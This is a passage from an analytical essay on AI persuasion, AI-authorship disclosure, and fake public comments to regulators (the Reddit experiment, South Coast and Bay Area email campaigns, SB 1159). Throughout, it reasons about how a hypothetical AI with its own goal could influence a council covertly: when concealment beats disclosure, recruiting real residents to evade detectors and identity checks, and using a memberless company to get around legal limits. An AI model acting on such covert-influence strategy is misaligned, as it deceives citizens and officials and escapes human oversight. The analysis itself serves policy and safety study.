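The loss of interest may be the more important finding for an AI that publishes openly. Participants in experiments read the text because a researcher asked them to, but a resident who sees "written by an AI" above an article about the ordinance can skip it. A label might therefore drive away many readers, even if those who kept reading found the argument just as convincing. Both studies date from mid-2024, though, when AI was less familiar. About half the British participants read a short explanation of generative AI before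 the article, and the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy less among them. This suggests that part of the penalty came from unfamiliarity and may already have shrunk.

### Trust in the person who used the AI

A label may do more harm to the person who passes on an AI's work. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all of them, people placed less trust in someone who admitted using AI than in someone who did not. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

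According to the abstract of the original paper, *The transparency dilemma*, the trust penalty appeared however people worded the disclosure, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear. News readers may be more forgiving, since *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure of AI use in news writing led to this penalty.

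In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust using Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and reading a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Participants who saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less, with an average score of 2.38 against 2.81 for the others. The effect seemed to begin with a sense that his behaviour wasn't normal, which corresponds to cognitive legitimacy. People who found it abnormal also thought him less committed to his job and less authentic, and so trusted him less. The sample was small, and people particularly want a dismissal letter to come from a human being, but a second experiment confirmed the pattern.

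If this explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as using AI at work comes to seem normal. It also implies that listeners could think less of an AI's human proxies without discounting the AI's arguments. For example, a resident who told the council that a chatbot had written her speech might persuade the members but leave them wondering how much she cared about the ordinance.

Exposure reduced trust even more than disclosure did in these experiments, and Schilke and Reimann suggest that being open about AI may therefore be the better policy. But that depends on how likely people are to get caught. If disclosure loses someone 16% of an audience's trust and exposure loses all of it, concealment loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 16%. A scheme with ten informed helpers would have only about a 2% chance of exposure over ten years, even at the highest leak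 rate that Grimes estimated. That rate is very uncertain, and the calculation considers only trust, not other consequences such as fines. Still, it suggests that the fear of losing trust would not by itself make a small, careful group disclose an AI's role. Schilke and Reimann make a similar point about workplaces, where they think compulsory disclosure would work if employers enforced it strictly, for example with software that detects AI text.

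### An AI that nobody identified

The best recent evidence of how persuasive AI can be comes from experiments in which researchers told participants nothing about who they were talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

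| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

People in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

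The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought they were talking to a machine, because most took part several times and the question might have affected later conversations. Many probably guessed, since the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one experiment, the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. People rated it as more human-like, but it became less persuasive and only matched the coached debaters. Seeming more human evidently did not make up for saying less, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of seeming human because the slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

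Hackenburg and colleagues say people might come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-written, but consider the evidence for this weak so far. The effects also faded, which is a more definite limit. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI trying to win a council election would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them. In all these conversations, the researchers used the AI as a tool and assigned the positions it argued for.

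### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich had an AI pretend to be people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum has 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments, the researchers used 34 accounts to post 1,532 comments between November 2024 and March 2025. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI writing, and the researchers did not ask the moderators for permission.

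*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), a post from the moderators to members, describes the experiment. The researchers used one AI model to guess a member's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another to write a reply tailored to those guesses. They checked every comment for harm before posting it, but they let the AI invent personal histories for the supposed authors. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. In one comment, the supposed author said that a 22-year-old woman had targeted him and several other children when he was 15.

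It is hard to say how persuasive the comments were. Members of the forum can award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and the moderators invited people to look up the deltas these accounts had received. The researchers also sent the moderators a draft of their results. But they decided not to publish after the story broke, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), so any claims the draft made about persuasion were not peer reviewed. The moderators also doubted the design, partly because the researchers had used several AI models for different parts of the work. Deltas are also a less precise measure than ratings taken before and after a conversation, because members choose whether to award them.

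The moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers told them, as the approved study plan required. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service, but later said it had not known about the experiment. An AI pursuing its own goal would have no plan requiring it to disclose itself, so it might stay hidden for longer. Nobody would be checking its comments for harm, either.

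Once people knew, they objected mainly to the deception, the invented identities and the profiling of members who had not agreed to take part in research. The moderators called the forum a "decidedly human space" and asked the university to apologise and to promise that the results would not be published. They also complained that the researchers had switched during the experiment from arguments based on values, which the university's ethics commission had approved, to personalised ones without consulting the commission. The commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter checks, but said that the risks had been minimal and the insights were important enough to publish. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university still stood by its approval of the study.

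The university soon changed its position, telling reporters that it would investigate and that the results would not be published. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university had known about the moderators' complaint before the public did, so the change was probably due more to publicity than to any new fact about the study.

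This is one of the clearest cases of exposure. The reactions show that people were angry with the researchers, but not whether members who had changed their minds about an issue changed them back on learning that the trauma counsellor did not exist, which would matter most to an AI trying to influence people.

Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that a policy expert had written an AI-generated message, then revealed the truth at the end, as research ethics requires. If they had then asked those participants for their opinion of the policy again, they would have measured the effect of learning afterwards that an AI wrote the message, as well as the effect of disclosing it from the start.

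### Arguments and claims that depend on the speaker

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Labels had little effect on opinions about a policy, a small effect on how accurate a text seemed, and a larger effect on trust in a person who used AI. The outcry on Reddit was mostly about deception. The same person could accept an article's argument about basic income, find the article slightly less accurate, trust the journalist less for using AI, and be angry that the people quoted in it were invented.

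Whether people discount a message also depends on its content. An argument gives reasons that readers can weigh for themselves, so it can persuade them whoever wrote it. Suppose a letter to a city council says that a cap on data centres would save little because most of the city's electricity use is in the early evening. Anyone can check the timing of that use in the utility's records, whether the letter came from a resident, a company or an AI.

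Other claims depend on who is speaking. A promise in a letter to "vote against any member who supports this cap" matters only if the writer has a vote. A witness's statement that the data centre's generators ran all night is evidence only if she was there to hear them. A baker who says that higher bills forced him to close deserves sympathy, and perhaps help, only if his bakery existed. When readers learn that an AI made up the voter, the witness or the baker, they have no reason to give the claim any weight. A sound argument about early-evening demand in the same letter would still be sound.

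This is probably why the policy messages lost so little of their persuasiveness when they were labelled as AI-written. Gallegos and colleagues similarly think that logical, fact-based writing may be credible whatever its source, and they expect a larger penalty for AI messages that sound more personal and human. They also doubt that many people would use AI to write such messages if the law required them to label it as the author. That seems right for anyone who obeys the law, but a front organisation posing as a group of residents would leave the label off.

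An AI can also write for a real person. If the baker had asked a chatbot to help him describe how he lost his shop, his claim would be just as true. Council members might think a little less of him for it, as Schilke and Reimann's participants thought less of the managing director, but they would still have a constituent who had lost his business. Learning that a speaker had help writing is therefore much less damaging than learning that the speaker doesn't exist. This gives an AI a strong reason to look for real residents who already dislike the cap and help them write, instead of inventing people as the Zurich researchers did.

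The distinction is less clear in practice, because most arguments contain facts that readers don't check. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The number of false claims a persuader made was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied. Few people could check 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, so they were partly taking the AI's word for them. To that extent, the argument depended on participants' trust in a speaker they knew nothing about.

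### An AI with something to gain

A stake in the outcome would be a better reason to doubt an AI's word than the fact that it is a machine. None of the experiments described here told participants that the AI stood to gain if they agreed with it. Gallegos and colleagues presented it as an expert, and Wang and colleagues named it as the author of a news article. The British experiment came slightly closer, because half the participants read an article that gave only the case for basic income, but they still had no reason to think ChatGPT would benefit from the policy. The AI label lowered perceived accuracy by about the same amount for the one-sided article as for the balanced one.

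Sales are an obvious place to look for better evidence, because a shop's chatbot plainly serves the shop. Hackenburg and colleagues cite work from 2026 showing that AI can persuade people to buy things. But the interest there is still the seller's, and customers are much more used to sellers than they would be to an AI that wanted electricity for itself.

People who knew the AI had a stake in the outcome would probably discount some parts of its case more than others. They would have little reason to doubt a figure they could look up, but good reason to doubt a forecast that only the AI had the data to make, or its assurance that it had left out nothing important.

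The AI could lose much of its advantage if people checked its claims before making up their minds. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could not easily check the AI's claims with another system, because the chat software did not let them copy and paste. Residents could give all 37 claims to their own AI before the council voted.

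## Whether exposure of AI authorship changes official decisions

If the council learned before its vote that an AI had written most of the letters against the ordinance, it could check their claims, disregard the letters or delay the decision. If it learned a year later, it would have to decide whether to reopen a settled matter. It could respond only if someone discovered the AI's role, and early tests suggest that officials seldom detect AI writing by reading it.

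### Whether officials can tell

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators could recognise emails written by GPT-3, then the best text generator available. They sent about 7,000 legislators more than 30,000 emails on six issues, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3. They counted the replies, reasoning that legislators who recognised a machine's email wouldn't bother to answer it. On three issues, legislators answered both kinds of email about equally often. On the other three, they answered GPT-3's emails less often, by about four percentage points on average, so the gap across all six issues was about two points.

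Replies from legislators are a rough measure of whether exposing AI authorship changes official decisions. A legislator's staff may send everyone the same polite answer, including writers they suspect of being bots, and a reply doesn't show that a letter influenced a vote.

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the language model GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them to a federal website over four days, and they made up 55% of the 1,810 comments it received. He then withdrew them. When he asked people to sort a sample of comments into human and machine-written, they did no better than guessing.

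Both tests are old. AI now writes much better, but readers have also had years to learn to recognize its style. In 2025 Jenna Russell and colleagues asked people who often use chatbots for writing to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles, and the majority vote of five such people was wrong about only one. A council clerk who drafts with a chatbot every day might do well too, though a clerk with hundreds of short emails to read would have less time and less text to judge from.

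Detection software has also improved. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text. Two years later, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several detectors. The best, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer. Its competitors did worse, especially on short texts and on texts that another program had reworded to disguise them. The comparison predates the models of 2026, so the error rates may have risen or fallen since.

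Even a good detector would cause problems for a public agency. Suppose an AI wrote 1,000 of the 20,000 letters an agency receives, and the detector flags 95% of these and 1% of the human letters. It would flag 950 AI letters and 190 human ones. If the agency threw out every flagged letter, one in six of the discarded letters would be human-written.

### Checking the sender instead of the text

A text detector also cannot show whether a real resident holds the opinion in a letter, which is what a council usually wants to know. It would flag a genuine letter from a baker who asked a chatbot to help him describe losing his shop, but miss a letter that a lobbyist typed himself and sent under a stranger's name. To catch the lobbyist, the council would have to contact the person whose name he used.

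Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the constituents had no idea what the replies were about, according to Takemura in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The commissioners discovered this by accident and without software, and it didn't matter whether an AI had written the emails.

A website that required proof of identity would stop most impersonation, but it would also put off some people who have good reasons to comment anonymously, such as a tenant who doesn't want her landlord to read her complaint about him. California's open meeting law for local bodies lets people comment without giving their real names. The group Oakland Privacy pointed this out in its objections to a recent bill, which are quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

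The approach that looks safest for an AI is to find real residents who dislike the cap and help them write letters. An identity check would miss this too, because the residents would truthfully confirm that they had sent the letters.

### The South Coast emails

The best-documented recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had to make electric models 30% of their sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

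More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote. The district usually gets fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times on 17 February, made the source of the emails widely known. Public records showed that they had come through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

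In August 2025 Klink boasted about the campaign in a sponsored magazine article, saying that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". Consultants need to advertise their successes to get more work, but an AI with its own goal would not, and a campaign that nobody boasted about might have stayed unknown for longer.

The district's staff were also suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages came from a single CiviClick address, although they appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

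Five replies are far too few to show that most of the emails were fake, though critics have treated those three denials as proof. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people whose names had been misused had more reason to write back. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that the three had forgotten, which is possible, as people do click through online forms without much thought. The district said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

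It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. According to Wilkins, in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*, CiviClick advertises an AI message generator that varies the wording automatically, which would make a mass mailing harder to recognise than identical form letters. Clevinger told the Los Angeles Times after the story appeared that AI had not written the emails, though he said other clients were using that feature. The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts his denial. Even if AI did write some of them, it was a tool for Klink and whoever paid him. If Clevinger is telling the truth, this best-known case of AI swaying regulators involved no AI writing, and what came to light was a hidden organiser and some disputed names.

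### How many votes the emails had to move

Twelve of the board's 13 voting members voted, and the rules failed 7 to 5. If one opponent had switched sides, the vote would have tied 6–6, and a tied proposal normally fails. If two had switched, the rules would have passed 7 to 5. The emails therefore changed the outcome only if at least two members voted no because of them. One would have been enough if the thirteenth member had been there to vote yes.

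If each of the seven members had a 10% chance of voting yes without the emails, independently of the others, the chance that at least two would have done so is about 15%. If each had a 30% chance, it rises to 67%. The members weren't really independent, since they talked to one another and heard the same arguments, but the figures show how much the result depends on each member's chance of voting yes without the emails, which nobody has measured.

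People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the decision. Klink said the same, but he and CiviClick had a commercial interest in saying so. The seven members have never said how they would have voted without the emails, and they might not know.

The rules' defeat has many other possible explanations. The gas industry had won concessions long before the vote. According to The Independent's *Southern California air regulators weigh a plan to phase out gas furnaces*, the original proposal would have required zero-emission replacements in homes from 2029, but the district replaced this requirement with sales targets and fees after strong opposition from Southern California Gas and other businesses. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion piece by critics of the campaign,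 says the rules had been watered down almost to "toothlessness" by the time of the vote, but still credits the emails with defeating them.

The industry also lobbied local politicians. Klink said that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. This matters because most of the board's members are local politicians and would take a letter from a neighbouring mayor seriously. Late on the night before the vote, the US Attorney for the region threatened to sue the district if it adopted the rules, according to KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025). The threat was credible because a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023. About 250 people joined the board meeting, and many of the opponents were worried about cost.

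Earthjustice's *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, a statement by supporters of the rules on the day of the decision, attributes the defeat to months of misinformation from industry groups and their lobbying of local officials. It does not mention the emails, which became the main explanation only after February 2026, when they had also become a scandal.

The emails could still have affected the vote, despite the earlier lobbying. A weaker rule should have been easier to pass, but this one still failed, so something may have cost it support in the final months. The mayor of Riverside, who voted no, denied that the gas company had any special influence on her. Board members who voted no said they were responding to constituents' concerns, and they may have had in mind the thousands of emails that appeared to come from constituents.

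The emails probably helped confirm what the members were already hearing from mayors and businesses. They may have changed the outcome of a vote this close, but so may the threatened lawsuit or the cost of living. Attributing the result to an AI is as difficult as attributing it to a consultant who lobbied two council members over lunch.

### What happened after the exposure

The board has not reversed its June 2025 decision to send the rules back to a committee. It could have revived the rules without overturning that decision, but by March 2026 the district had set no date to reconsider them, and there is no report of a new vote by November 2026.

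California Environmental Voters announced that environmental groups had asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. The groups also offered an online search tool for checking whether anyone had sent a comment in your name. In March, 22 state and local officials also asked for an investigation, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and no charges or findings are known since then.

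The state legislature acted much faster. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 shortly after the story appeared and cited the story as a reason for the bill. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. Exposure therefore changed the rules for future campaigns within eight months, but not the decision that had caused the outrage.

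The political difficulty of each step helps explain that. Nobody in the legislature had to defend fake comments, but to revive the rules on gas heaters, board members would have had to take on the same mayors, businesses and federal lawyers as before.

### A campaign caught before the vote

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a similar campaign came to light about eight months before the decision. The Bay Area Air District had adopted a rule in 2023 that would require anyone replacing a gas water heater from January 2027 to install one that emits no nitrogen oxides, usually an electric heat pump. The Common Sense Coalition, a project of the Bay Area Council business association, sent the district emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. In March 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never written the emails sent in their names. One called his "forged".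 The association denied using AI.

Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 letters came from the software company. Lobbying disclosures showed that the oil company Chevron gave the Bay Area Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. The association would not say what the money was for. If any of it paid for the campaign against the rule, the bad publicity in March had not deterred Chevron.

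The district's board therefore knew about the disputed emails before it decided, but it still gave the opponents much of what they wanted. On 4 November 2026, it voted 16 to 1 to delay the rule by a year and exempt many households, including those on low incomes and those without room for a heat pump. One member who voted for the change said the exemptions were "big enough to drive a truck through". Reyes-Velarde reports in *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters* that they could remove about half of the pollution cuts the rule was meant to achieve.

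Exposure evidently did not discredit the argument about cost. The district itself estimated that a heat pump water heater costs about $3,500 more to install than a gas one, regardless of who pointed it out. *Bay Area Air District Delays Ban on Installing New Gas-Fed Water Heaters* (Sonoma Valley Sun, 2026) reports board chair Lynda Hopkins saying that the board had raised "real questions about cost" in May, two months after people learned of the emails. The members may well have heard the same worries from people they knew were real.

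The Bay Area rule survived, unlike the South Coast rules in Southern California. Menconi's *Delayed gas water heater ban divides South Bay* reports that opponents had wanted the board to scrap the rule and supporters were relieved that it didn't. Early exposure may not explain the different outcomes, because the two situations also differed in other ways. The Bay Area rule was already law, so opponents needed a majority to remove it, while the South Coast rules needed a majority to pass. The Bay Area board had also received only dozens of disputed letters, compared with 20,000 in Southern California.

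### Whether timing explains the difference

Exposure seems likely to matter mainly when it comes before a decision. Officials can ignore a letter they haven't yet acted on, but reversing a decision takes a new vote, and people may have spent money in the meantime. Three older cases help test this, though only one involved AI.

| Case | What was hidden | When it came out | What happened to the decision |
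|---|---|---|---|
| US net neutrality, 2017 | Millions of comments in other people's names | Partly before the vote, fully in 2021 | Regulators voted as planned |
| Entergy, New Orleans, 2018 | Paid supporters at public hearings | Two months after the vote | Approval stood, with a $5 million fine |
| Porto Alegre, Brazil, 2023 | ChatGPT had drafted an ordinance | After it became law | The law stood |
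| South Coast, 2025 | Who organised 20,000 emails | Eight months after the vote | Rejection stood |
| Bay Area, 2026 | Emails in other people's names | Eight months before the vote | Rule delayed and weakened |

The energy company Entergy wanted to build a gas-fired power plant in New Orleans. Some of the supporters who filled the city council's hearings were actors, paid about $60 to attend or $200 to speak. The council approved the plant in March 2018, and the news site The Lens revealed the payments in May. Entergy said a contractor had arranged them without its knowledge, but the council's investigators concluded that the company knew or should have known. The council fined Entergy $5 million and let the approval stand. The company had already spent heavily on the plant, and customers might have had to pay for it even if the council had stopped construction.

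Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write the water meter ordinance that Kolt mentions, which would stop the city charging residents to replace stolen meters. He submitted the draft without telling his 35 colleagues how he had written it, and they passed it unanimously. He revealed ChatGPT's role after the ordinance took effect in November 2023. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent, but then decided that such laws would probably become common. The disclosure didn't change the text, which the council could read when it voted, or the policy, which it liked.

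Rosário said that if he had told his colleagues about the AI authorship beforehand, they would not even have put the proposal to a vote. His statement is the most direct support for the timing hypothesis, because he knew the council and had a vote in it. But he was also justifying his own secrecy, so he had reason to exaggerate the risk.

The net neutrality case is evidence for the opposite conclusion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received about 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. A college student had submitted 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under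 invented names. Those behind the fake comments mostly used templates and simple software, not anything like today's AI.

The full count of fake comments on the FCC's plan to repeal net neutrality rules came out only in 2021. But months before the vote, reporters had found people who denied writing the comments submitted in their names. New York's attorney general had also publicly complained that the FCC was not helping him investigate. The FCC still repealed the rules in December 2017, by three votes to two along party lines. The majority said it had considered the substance of the comments rather than their number. It had also made its position clear long before the vote, so it was not relying on the fake comments.

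The evidence therefore supports only part of the hypothesis. All three decisions that officials made before the exposure survived. But in the two cases where people knew at least part of the truth before the decision, the side with the best-known fake comments still got most or all of what it wanted. Early exposure may be necessary to change a decision, but it isn't sufficient.

Exposure may have more effect where the hidden AI is part of the proceeding itself. In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in a New York appeals court, played a video in which a young man began to argue his case. One of the judges asked who the man was, and Dewald admitted that he had generated him with AI. She had the video turned off within seconds and told Dewald that she did not appreciate being misled. She then let him argue the case himself, because as the plaintiff he still had a right to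 be heard. If an AI had been using a human proxy and was exposed in the same way, it would have lost the person speaking for it, but would not necessarily have lost the lawsuit.

### The cases that are missing

These five cases are a poor sample because we only know about the campaigns that someone discovered, and those tend to be careless. Both California campaigns attached real people's names to letters, so a reporter could telephone those people. If the organisers had asked permission for every letter, there would have been much less to report. If Weiss had not withdrawn his comments, they would have entered the record as ordinary opinions.

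The known cases leave out successful campaigns that stayed secret, which makes exposure look more common than it is. They also leave out some failures. If a clerk notices that 50 letters sound alike and sets them aside, the campaign has been detected early, but journalists won't hear of it. Journalists also have more reason to investigate a controversial decision after officials have made it, so late exposures are probably overrepresented.

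A better test would be to send officials letters about a decision they had not yet made, tell a random half of them before they voted that an AI had organised the letters, and compare the two groups' votes. Ethics boards would probably not approve this for a real ordinance, but they might approve a version in which retired council members vote on a hypothetical ordinance.

### What disclosure laws would have caught

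Several laws now require people to disclose their use of AI, but they would have applied to little of this activity. California's bot law, in force since 2019, bans using a bot online to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An air board's vote is not an election, so the law would not have covered the South Coast emails even if a bot had written and sent every one.

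Senate Bill 1159 comes closer and, as an ordinary California statute, should take effect on 1 January 2027. It bans anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has dealt with a government agency, though that section names no penalty. The ban does not cover letters sent in other people's names without AI, though older fraud laws may. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast letters, the ban might not have applied to them either. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

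The law also allows agencies to use AI verification tools, which California's AI Transparency Act requires makers of AI systems to provide. But these makers have to put hidden markers only in the images, video and audio their systems produce, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The tools might have identified Dewald's avatar, if the act covered its maker, but public comments are mostly text, and the tools would be of no use with 20,000 emails.

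The European Union's rules are broader. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, amendments that took effect that July, postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems but not most of Article 50. Makers of AI generators must add machine-readable marks to the generators' output, including text, though the Omnibus gave makers of generators already on the market a few more months to do so. Systems that deal directly with people must make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility.

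If a European city were considering the ordinance, an AI agent that emailed council members on its own would have to identify itself as an AI. But a resident who asked a chatbot to draft her letter would not have to tell anyone. A front organisation could publish AI-written articles against the cap without a label if it had an editor check them. The text might still carry a machine-readable mark, but the mark would help only if it survived rewording and the council looked for it. The publishing rule would probably not have required Rosário to disclose anything, because he had read the draft and put his name to it.

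None of these laws would have affected the actors in New Orleans, who were human. Lobbying rules, which cover money rather than AI, might have revealed Entergy's payments.

Senate Bill 1159 also leaves a gap that an AI with a goal of its own could use. Under the law, artificial intelligence is not a "person" for the purposes of California's rules on public records, open meetings and several other forms of public participation. According to the text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), these rules presuppose participants with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community". Yet in the public records law, "person" still includes corporations and limited liability companies, which are not conscious either. If Bayern is right that software can control a company with no members, an AI barred from requesting the city's records in its own name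 could send the same request through its company.
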